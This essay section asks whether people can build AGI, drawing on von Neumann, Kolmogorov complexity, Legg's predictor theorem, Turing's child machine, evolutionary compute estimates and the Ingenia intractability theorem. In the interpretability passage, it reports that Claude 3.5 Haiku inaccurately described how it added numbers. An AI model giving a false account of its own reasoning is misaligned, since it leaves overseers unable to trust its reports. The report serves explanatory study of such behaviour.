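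### Can a maker produce something more complex than itself?

Machines usually make things simpler than themselves. A lathe, for example, can make screws but not another lathe. If this were a law of nature, humans could build only machines less complex than themselves.

Living things are an obvious exception, and in the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could be one too. His design has four parts:

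1. A constructor, which reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from a supply of parts.
2. A copier, which duplicates any description.
3. A controller, which tells the constructor to build, tells the copier to copy, and attaches the copy to the new machine.
4. A written description of the constructor, copier and controller.

When this machine runs, it builds another constructor, copier and controller and gives them a copy of the description, which completes the replica. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine uses it twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. Cells use DNA in much the same two ways.

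If someone adds plans for an extra device to the description, the offspring and all its descendants will have that device. A random copying error can have a similar effect, and if the change happens to be useful, natural selection can preserve it. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can produce only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can produce equals and sometimes superiors. He admitted that his notion of complexity was vague, and he couldn't say exactly where the threshold was.

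Humans are above von Neumann's complexity threshold in at least one sense, since they have children. But parents rely on a genetic description they didn't have to write, and AGI's designers have no such description to follow. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is a counterexample to the supposed law that a machine can only build things simpler than itself, but it doesn't show how to build a mind.

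Information theory offers a more exact version of the law. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of pi have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no shorter way to describe it than to list the results. If a program turns some input into an output, then

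K(output) ≤ K(program) + K(input) + c

This is because anyone who has the program and the input can recreate the output by running the program on the input. The constant c is the length of the instruction to do so, and it is the same for every program and input.

We can treat a group of researchers as the program and everything they observe as the input. If they observed nothing, they could not produce a design much more complex, in this sense, than themselves. But this limit doesn't prevent them from producing AGI, because a machine that matches a human being need not be more complex than one, and the formula allows the output to be as complex as the program.

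Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability, so a limit on it doesn't prevent designers from producing something much better than themselves. Programmers have calculated perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. The resulting tables fill more than ten terabytes, and no grandmaster can play these endings as well. Yet the tables' Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, since a fairly short program generated them from the rules of chess.

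If the design did have to be more complex than its designers, they could get the extra information from the world. Every measurement, photograph or coin toss adds to the input side of the formula. A whole human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, roughly as much as a few minutes of high-quality video. Most of the world's data would be useless for designing a mind, and the formula doesn't identify which data would help. But brain scans and the written record of human thought are plausible places to start, and developers already train AI systems on trillions of words.

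### Predictors too powerful for proof

A related theorem by Shane Legg, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, does set a limit on theory. His *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) is about predictors, programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg assumes it has unlimited data, memory and time.

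No predictor can learn every sequence that a computer can generate, because for any predictor a computer can generate a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. If a predictor always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111... If it guesses 0 at first and then always repeats the last symbol, the sequence is 101010... The program that generates such a sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

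So simple predictors can't be very powerful. A predictor has power n if it can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. Legg proves that such a predictor must have a complexity of at least about n bits, and that predictors of every power exist.

His most striking result is that beyond a certain n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor has power n, even though some do. His proof goes roughly like this:

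1. Suppose that a formal system can prove, for some very large n, that a certain predictor has power n.
2. A program could then search through all the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for any predictor, and print that predictor.
3. The search program would be short. It needs only the rules of the formal system and the number n, and even if n is a million, writing it down takes only about 20 bits.
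4. So the predictor has a short description, although any predictor of power n must have a complexity of about n bits. This is a contradiction.

Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system, the limit is at an n of around 1,000, or 125 bytes, about as much as a short text message. He concludes that nobody can discover extremely powerful predictors by mathematics, and that developing very general ones must at some point become mainly experimental.

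This would be a serious obstacle for someone who refused to build AGI without first proving how powerful it was, but people could still find a powerful predictor by trial and error. Tests could never establish that a predictor will learn every sequence up to a given complexity, but AGI doesn't need to learn them all. If human minds are computable, they can't learn every sequence either. To qualify as AGI, a machine only has to do what people can do, and we can test that.

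The sequences that require complex predictors are also ones that nobody could compute in practice. Legg shows that a single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, after a certain point, always produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. By the 300th symbol, 2ⁿ is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. But this predictor is itself hopelessly slow, because it tries every program up to n bits long, so Legg's work leaves open how complex a *fast* general predictor would have to be.

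### Would a limit at the human level be a coincidence?

None of these arguments shows that people are unable to design AGI, though people might still have a limit that nobody has identified. Chalmers finds it rather implausible that humans can create intelligence only up to their own level. The range of possible minds is huge, and it would be odd if our ability to create them ended exactly at our own level.

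This is a reasonable reply to someone who accepts that people can build human-level AI but denies that they can go further. It is much weaker against someone who thinks people can't even get that far, because a limit anywhere below human level would stop them, and that wouldn't require a coincidence. Beavers, for example, can build dams but can't design a machine as clever as a beaver.

A general rule that no mind can design a better one than itself would also explain a limit at exactly the human level, because the limit would depend on the designer and be higher for a cleverer species. But the rule would need a reason to believe it, and the arguments from self-knowledge and complexity don't provide one.

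We also can't assume that people are intelligent enough to design a mind. We may well be near the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, since our ancestors presumably started building civilisations not long, by evolutionary standards, after they became able to. The AI researcher Drew McDermott said that it would be surprising if that minimum were also the maximum possible, and Chalmers agrees. If we are near the minimum, intelligence much greater than ours is probably possible.

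The coincidence argument has become stronger since Chalmers made it in 2010. At that time, a limit on human design could have been almost anywhere above the level of a chess program. People have since built machines that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. If intelligence were a single scale, a limit that ruled out AGI would have to fall in the fairly small gap between these machines and AGI.

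But the gap might consist of one or two abilities, such as the creativity that Deutsch describes, and it would be no coincidence if people were bad at designing just those. Someone who believes this should name the ability and explain why neither theory nor trial and error could produce it. McGinn at least tried to give such an argument about theories of consciousness, but building AGI doesn't require such a theory. Chomsky's suggestion that behaviour might be a mystery is more relevant, but it isn't yet a reason to think that behaviour is one.

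## Can people build a mind without understanding how it works?

People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was. They tried things, kept whatever worked and passed on the recipe. If people can make a mind in the same way, it matters much less whether they are clever enough to design one.

Turing (1950) proposed something like this in his paper on the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in a typed conversation. He doubted that a program would need more than a billion binary digits to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be thrown away, but he wanted a quicker way.

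### The child machine

Alan Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that programming one would be fairly easy. He didn't expect the first attempt to be good, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again.

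Turing compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution because a person isn't limited to random mutations and, after finding the cause of a weakness, can probably think of a change that would fix it.

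Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. The teacher doesn't need to know how the machine produces that behaviour, and Turing expected teachers to be largely ignorant of what happened inside it. He thought this made it strange to insist that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

Teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be slow, because each one conveys so little information. Turing imagined a child who had to learn a poem by guessing its words, was hit for every wrong guess, and would be very sore by the end. He therefore wanted the teacher to have other ways of communicating too. He had taught one child machine a few things, but said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

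### What engineers choose and what training finds

Today's language models are child machines of a sort, and they learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text. A neural network is a long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Engineers choose the general shape of the formula, the text, the score to improve and how far to move the weights at each step. The weights start out random. Suppose the text includes the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove." The training program feeds in the first six words, and the network, which has a vocabulary of 50,000 words, gives each word about the same chance of coming next, so "stove" gets 0.002%. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would make "stove" more or less likely, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes it more likely. Now "stove" might get 0.003%. The program does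 the same with the rest of the text, which may run to trillions of words. By the end, "stove" might get 40% and "hob" 20%, and the same weights are also used to predict words in recipes, contracts and algebra. Engineers wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights without choosing their final values or specifying what a kettle is.

Developers usually add a later stage closer to Turing's rewards. The model attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

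Engineers have made a lot of progress with this procedure without a theory of conversation. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, continued the words "Albert Einstein is known for" with a muddled scene in which Albert takes a phone call from someone named Veronica, showers and grabs a bottle of wine. GPT-6 Astra, which has a near-perfect FrontierMath score, took more than fifty million times as much arithmetic to train as the 2018 model.

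Looking inside a finished network doesn't quickly reveal how it works. Anthropic was already selling Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, when its researchers worked out in 2025 how the model added 36 and 59. Some pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while others worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. Nobody had designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it replied that it had added the ones and carried the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers' technique gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

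### When a search succeeds

Trial and error doesn't always work. A combination lock with ten dials has ten billion settings, and a thief who gets no hint until all ten dials are right needs about five billion tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right number, he needs at most a hundred.

Training can search for good weights step by step because slightly better weights usually get a slightly better score. But it is hard to know in advance whether these small improvements will continue all the way to general intelligence, and van Rooij and her colleagues think they have proved that no feasible search can get there.

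The traditional reason for optimism is that a blind search has already succeeded. Natural selection has no foresight and no understanding of brains, yet it produced human beings. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that it was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument in steps, roughly like this:

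1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. So engineers will probably do it before too long.

Step 3 sounds plausible because engineers can plan. But Shulman and Bostrom note that confidence in engineers has to rest on evidence other than evolution. Engineers have built aircraft that fly faster than any bird, but nobody can build a mosquito, which finds its own food and reproduces.

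Another version of the argument replaces step 3 with brute force. If evolution produced intelligence without much luck, engineers could run artificial evolution on a fast enough computer and get intelligence too, even if they had no good ideas of their own.

### What it would cost to replay evolution

To estimate how fast the computer would have to be, Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that would make 10²⁴, and they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of its life, where an operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The cost of simulating every neuron for that long is therefore

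10²⁵ × 10³ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations

Nobody knows how detailed the simulated neurons would have to be, so the published estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a computer that finished the job in a year, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. The low end looks about a thousand times too low, given the savings that Shulman and Bostrom say a cruder simulation would bring, but even that would be far out of reach.

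The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, which she called the evolution anchor. She assumed that our typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system that performs 10,000 operations a second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. She thought this much computation or less would very likely be enough to train an AI that could transform the economy.

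For comparison, Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives a figure for GPT-4, and the research institute Epoch AI gives one for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. AI companies rarely publish such details, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates.

| Computation | Estimate by | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | Cotra | about 10²⁴ |
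| Training GPT-4 (2023) | Construction Physics | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | Epoch AI | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Internazionale | nearly 10²⁷ |
| Replaying evolution | Cotra | about 10⁴¹ |
| Replaying evolution | Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used, about 10⁴¹ operations, is about a hundred trillion times the figure for training GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach Cotra's figure in about twenty years, but the growth almost certainly can't last that long. Internazionale reports that the energy needed for the largest runs doubles every year and that by 2030 it may be comparable to what New York uses now. Another sixteen years of doubling would bring it to about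 65,000 times New York's current use, far more than all the world's power stations produce.

Nobody is going to simulate evolution animal by animal, but that doesn't put AGI out of reach. Evolution searched for intelligence very wastefully, so the length of its search doesn't show how much searching is necessary.

Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. It had to produce the chemistry that powers cells, which engineers can replace with electricity, and keep immune systems evolving against parasites. The same lethal mutations occurred again and again. Intelligence often gave no net advantage, since a large brain needs a lot of food and an animal that will soon die has little time to use what it learns. Training by small corrections avoids much of this waste, because the program calculates a useful direction to adjust every weight instead of waiting for a helpful mutation.

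Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether engineers might cut the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), 10, or 25. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Cotra's figure is 14 orders of magnitude. A cut of 10 would still leave a replay needing far too much computation. A cut of 25 would let a laptop finish one in about a day, which is hard to believe after seventy years of difficulty. Without a better estimate of the reduction, the brute-force version of the argument doesn't establish much.

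The estimates also cover only nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how much computation it would take to simulate the world around the animals. One reply suggests that the animals might not need a realistic world and could play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. On Cotra's assumptions, using as much computation for the surroundings as for the brains would only double the total, but it would provide just 10,000 operations a second for each animal's surroundings. That may be enough for a simple game, but it would be far too little to simulate a pond.

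A large number of operations doesn't guarantee a good result either. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 performed better because OpenAI had found better techniques for the later stages of training. GPT-6 Astra's training took about a thousand times as many operations as Cotra estimates a human brain performs while growing up, and people still argue about whether it is AGI.

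### Was evolution lucky?

Both versions of the evolutionary argument depend on step 2, the claim that producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution. The fact that evolution produced us does not show this, because any intelligent beings that evolved would observe the same thing about themselves, even if evolution almost never produces intelligence.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only observe worlds where observers like us exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, brains can improve by small steps all the way to human intelligence, and human intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, there is no such path, and only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever gets there. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. In terms of the combination lock,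 the thief who got in may have followed the clicks, or may be the one in billions who guessed the number.

Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations for replaying evolution is also far too low if evolution was lucky. If intelligence arises on only one in ten billion planets with life, engineers would have to simulate about ten billion planets to expect one success, which would raise the total to 10⁵¹ operations.

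Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from the fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers in our reference class, a group we belong to, such as humans or intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

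Suppose there are 10¹² planets with life, and we start out thinking that two hypotheses are equally likely:

- **Easy:** intelligence arises on 1 planet in 10, so about 10¹¹ planets have it.
- **Hard:** intelligence arises on 1 planet in 10¹⁰, so about 100 planets have it.

Under self-sampling, we ask what fraction of evolved intelligent beings would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. All of them would under either hypothesis, so the odds stay at about 1 to 1, and we learn almost nothing from the fact that we evolved.

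Under self-indication, we multiply the odds by the number of observers in our position. If every planet with intelligence has about the same number, this gives

10¹¹ : 100 = 10⁹ : 1

We should then be a billion times as confident in the easy hypothesis as in the hard one, before looking at a single fossil.

The self-sampling result assumes that intelligent life would evolve somewhere even if its evolution is hard. If intelligence arose on only 1 planet in 10¹³, there would be a 10% chance of any intelligent life among the 10¹² planets. Our existence would then favour the easy hypothesis by about 10 to 1, even under self-sampling. But if the universe is infinite, intelligent life evolves somewhere however hard it is, so our existence no longer favours the easy hypothesis.

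Self-indication would rescue step 2, but many people would sooner give up the assumption than accept its consequences. Shulman and Bostrom consider someone whose scientific evidence makes the 1-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as the easy one. If she accepts self-indication, she should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. And if she thought beforehand that there was any real chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, she must now be certain of it.

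Self-indication may favour a middling difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes billions of years to appear but is still fairly common. It gives weight to the number of observers who see what we see, and we live on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation. If intelligence usually appeared much sooner, there would be more civilisations but fewer as late as ours, so self-indication doesn't favour making intelligence as easy as possible.

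Self-sampling also has a problem, because its answer can depend on the reference class and there is no agreed way to choose one. But it lets evidence from biology count for more.

### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that we will find whatever was needed to produce us in our own ancestors, however unlikely it was, but not in other animals. So if cleverness evolved several times outside our own line, that is real evidence that evolving it is not very hard.

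Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate by sight and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, although nobody had trained her to. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and may be about as intelligent as apes.

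This is good evidence against a great stroke of luck somewhere between a worm's nervous system and a crow's brain. It can't rule out luck before or after that. In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists three ways to read it:

- Human intelligence is also fairly easy to evolve.
- The step from a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee to a human being is a hard one.
- The common ancestor happened to have a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

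The history of eyes shows how the third could happen. All eyes use proteins called opsins, and many share a gene called PAX6 that helps control how they grow. The common ancestor of animals with eyes already had both, so eyes may be harder to evolve from scratch than their development in many lines of animals suggests. In the same way, an obscure feature of that ancestor's nervous system might have made intelligence possible in octopuses, crows and people, and evolving that feature might have taken extraordinary luck.

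The second reading is harder to test, because nothing else on Earth has independently reached human-level intelligence. That might mean the last step is hard. But humans have become the dominant tool users and contributed to the extinction of many other species, so the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Crows may also think in a way that works well for crows but doesn't scale up, just as a chess program can't easily become a lawyer.

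### Counting lucky breaks

The timing of evolution is another clue, and the physicist Brandon Carter thought it suggested that intelligence arose on Earth by luck. Life here took about four billion years to produce a civilisation, and the sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Carter saw no reason why the average time needed to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it were much longer, most planets would run out of time, but the few civilisations that existed would still have evolved before their planets became uninhabitable. He concluded that intelligence probably fails to evolve on most planets like ours.

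The same reasoning also limits how many lucky breaks there can have been. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which the planet can support life. Suppose that evolution had to get through several hard steps in order, and that we look only at planets where it finished in time. On those planets, the steps tend to be spread out across the whole period. The more steps there are, the closer the last one is likely to come to the end. Humans arrived about 80% of the way through, and for a planet with *n* hard steps that succeeded at all, the chance of finishing that early is about

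0.8ⁿ

The economist Robin Hanson calculated that the chance is 21% with 7 hard steps. It falls to about 1% with 20 steps and about one in five billion with 100, so our history is unlikely to contain hundreds of them.

It could still contain a few enormous ones. Hanson imagined that people have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and that we hear only about those who succeed. Among the successes, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten, because anyone who took longer than an hour failed. Likewise, we can't learn from fossils whether a step would normally take ten billion years or ten trillion.

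The human line separated from the chimpanzee line about six million years ago, which leaves only about the last 0.1% of Earth's history. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period included at most one hard step, since two so close together would be a remarkable coincidence. One is easier to accept, because a species that can wonder about its origins is likely to appear soon after the last hard step it needed.

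### Evidence without the selection effect

Chalmers responded to Shulman and Bostrom in his reply to critics. He was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, and he agreed that selection effects don't cancel the evidence from octopuses. But he had no conclusive argument that people could match the complexity of evolution within centuries, which is partly why he ranked the evolutionary argument below the emulation argument. That ranking was sensible, because an engineer can copy a brain without knowing how lucky evolution was to produce it.

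Since then, machine learning has provided evidence that doesn't depend on this kind of luck. People would have existed to wonder about AI even if training neural networks had produced nothing useful. If general abilities were as hard to find as the combination to a silent lock, training should have stalled at the level of Albert and Veronica. Instead, it has progressed to GPT-6 Astra, using about a hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate for evolution.

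Part of the explanation is that these networks learned from text written by people, so they could use the results of human intelligence without repeating the evolutionary search that produced it. This helps engineers, who are free to use whatever evolution left behind, but it also means that success so far may not continue in areas where text is less useful. Training can improve only what its score measures, directly or indirectly. If AGI needs something like the ability to create new explanations that Deutsch describes, engineers can get it without understanding it, but they still need a score that rises as a machine gets closer to having it.

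## Has anyone proved that the engineering cannot be done?

Two groups claim to have proved that people can't build AGI, and neither denies that the brain is an ordinary physical object. Van Rooij and colleagues use the theory of computation to argue that no feasible search could find the right program. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could obtain the mathematical models that AGI would need.

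A valid proof that the engineering cannot be done would be far stronger evidence than seventy years of failed attempts, because it would also rule out approaches that nobody has thought of yet.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like AI by machine learning and has much better conditions than any real engineer. The data contain no errors or irrelevant details. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a program that behaves as people do exists, so Dr. Ingenia only has to find it.

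They call this problem AI-by-Learning. Each piece of data pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it. The pairs come from a probability distribution, D, which describes how often each situation arises and how people behave in it. A string of n zeros and ones describes each situation, so n measures how complicated the situations are. There is a finite set B of possible behaviours, and a smaller set Bₛ counts as human-like in situation s. Dr. Ingenia must find a program, no longer than some limit K, for an algorithm A. With a probability of at least δ(n), the algorithm has to meet this condition:

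Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the chance that A does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour blindly, and ε(n) is how much higher A's chance has to be. Suppose someone holds a door open for you, and only two of the eight possible responses are human-like: saying thanks and nodding. Blind picking succeeds 25% of the time. If δ and ε are both 1%, A has to succeed only 26% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's method can fail to find such an algorithm in 99 attempts out of 100.

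Both δ and ε may shrink as situations become more complicated, as long as they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. For example, they may shrink as fast as 1/n², but not as fast as 1/2ⁿ. When n is 100, 1/n² is one in ten thousand, while 1/2ⁿ is about one in 10³⁰.

Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this bar extremely low. If even Dr. Ingenia can't meet it, real engineers with messy data and higher ambitions should do worse.

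### What it means for the task to be hard

According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable. Dr. Ingenia might handle trivially simple situations, but van Rooij and colleagues conclude that realistic ones would require an astronomical amount of time or data.

This kind of growth is easy to underestimate. Suppose a method takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of n bits, so that each extra bit doubles the work, and a computer completes a billion steps a second. The word "Hello" takes up 40 bits in the usual encoding, so the computer would finish in about 18 minutes. "Good morning" takes up 96 bits and would take 2.5 trillion years, about 180 times the age of the universe.

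Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is hard by showing that a quick method for it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, rather than by counting steps. Suppose some of a host's 30 dinner guests are feuding, and the host wants to know whether everyone can sit round one table with no two enemies side by side. Anyone can check a proposed plan by walking round the table, but no known method quickly finds a plan for every pattern of feuds.

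NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, like this one, where a quick check can confirm a yes answer. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The host's problem is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for it would give us a quick method for every problem in NP.

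The hard problem behind the Ingenia theorem comes from Hirahara (2022), who proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs from examples is NP-hard. The question had been open since about 1990. In the version that van Rooij and colleagues use, called Perfect-vs-Chance, a computer receives strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. It also has a promise that one of these statements is true:

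- Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
- No program of at most k bits predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. Any advantage shrinks faster than 1/nᵈ, whatever d is.

The computer has to work out which one is true. This is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different. Ciphers help explain why, since the output of a good cipher looks random to anyone without the key, even though a short program produced it.

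The proof of the Ingenia theorem shows that a quick method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a method, M, solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give M the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and set the length limit K equal to k.
3. Run M many times and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

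If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a chance of at least δ of finding a program that beats a coin toss. When δ is 1%, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. A million fresh examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is guessing. If no good program exists, M can't find one, however many times it runs. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer, and it is quick if M is quick. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M can't exist.

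### Human behaviour is not arbitrary

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objected that D has two meanings in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as a description of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. So M might be good at learning human behaviour but useless on the labelled strings in step 2, just as a child can learn any human language but not every cipher a cryptographer could devise.

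The proof does work if M has to succeed on every such distribution, as its appendix requires. But then the theorem is only about learning arbitrary functions from examples. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have long known that some functions can't feasibly be learned.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people describing a photograph usually mention the objects in it. A learning method can exploit such regularities if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning a tendency to favour some patterns over others before seeing any data. The right bias can help enormously with a particular problem, though no bias helps with all of them. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture, learn from photographs much more easily than methods without such a bias.

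Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would make ImageNet intractable to learn, although neural networks were already learning it well in 2012. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" leaves the mathematics of the proof unchanged.

Language is an even more direct test, because van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to individual human abilities such as language and reasoning. Suppose the situation is a piece of text and the behaviour is the next word. If 20 words out of a vocabulary of 50,000 would sound natural, a random pick succeeds 0.04% of the time. Today's language models do far better, even when the text is as long as a novel.

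Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples that AI systems look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously, and go wrong in exponentially many situations. This may be true, but it doesn't support the theorem, which is about doing slightly better than chance in situations that people typically face. A system can do that while making a great many mistakes.

Calling a single target intractable is also a problem in general, because intractability is a property of a whole family of problems, and any one member might have a known answer. If some program behaves as people do, one very quick learning method is to ignore the data and print that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but Dr. Ingenia may use any method, so the theorem would have to rule this one out, and it can't do that when human behaviour is the only target.

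Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is arbitrary. People can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so perhaps the data would include the results of arbitrary computations. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include people's written working, and that the task may be unnatural if they don't. No machine could predict the messages someone produces with a secret, random code, but neither could another person. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

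Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning will lead to AGI. He accepts that people may never find the right inductive biases.

His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which restates the case for psychologists, repeats that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, but its main text doesn't answer the objection about D. It adds that existing computational models of human abilities are either feasible to run but narrow, or general but intractable. That is a reasonable criticism of existing models, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

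Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed needs a feasible procedure for it and a proof that the procedure works. Nobody has either. But most people who expect AGI think only that it is likely, and they can support that view with evidence of steady improvement, without proving that the improvement will continue.

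### The assumption behind the theorem

Even as a result about arbitrary functions, the Ingenia theorem depends on the unproven assumption that some problems in NP have no quick solution. If P and NP turned out to be the same, Perfect-vs-Chance would have a quick solution despite being NP-hard.

Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so the theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The assumption is that some problems in NP have no quick solution, even for a computer that can toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, and most of them believe it.

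In October 2026 a different assumption about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT problems, in which someone has to make n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be satisfied in up to three ways. A host drawing up a guest list might require, for instance, that Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carl stays away. With n possible guests, there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists. Computer scientists had found faster methods than trying them all, but the hypothesis held that every method would still take exponentially many steps, perhaps 1.1ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ.

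OpenAI published an AI system's refutation of the hypothesis on October 26, along with a computer-checked proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

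The "o(n)" means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like the square root of n, a problem with 10,000 choices would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰, instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The notation also covers exponents much closer to n. None of this settles whether P equals NP.

The Ingenia theorem doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect it. But the refutation weakens the inference from "NP-hard" to "astronomical". If NP ⊄ BPP, the number of steps needed to solve an NP-hard problem must outgrow every fixed power of n, but it need not grow exponentially. The refutation removes a standard reason to expect something close to exponential growth.

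An algorithm can be too slow to be practical even if its running time grows more slowly than exponentially. For example, one that takes n raised to the power log₂ n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps when n is 1,000. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't necessarily give us a faster way to learn, because translating a learning problem into 3-SAT may make the problem much bigger.

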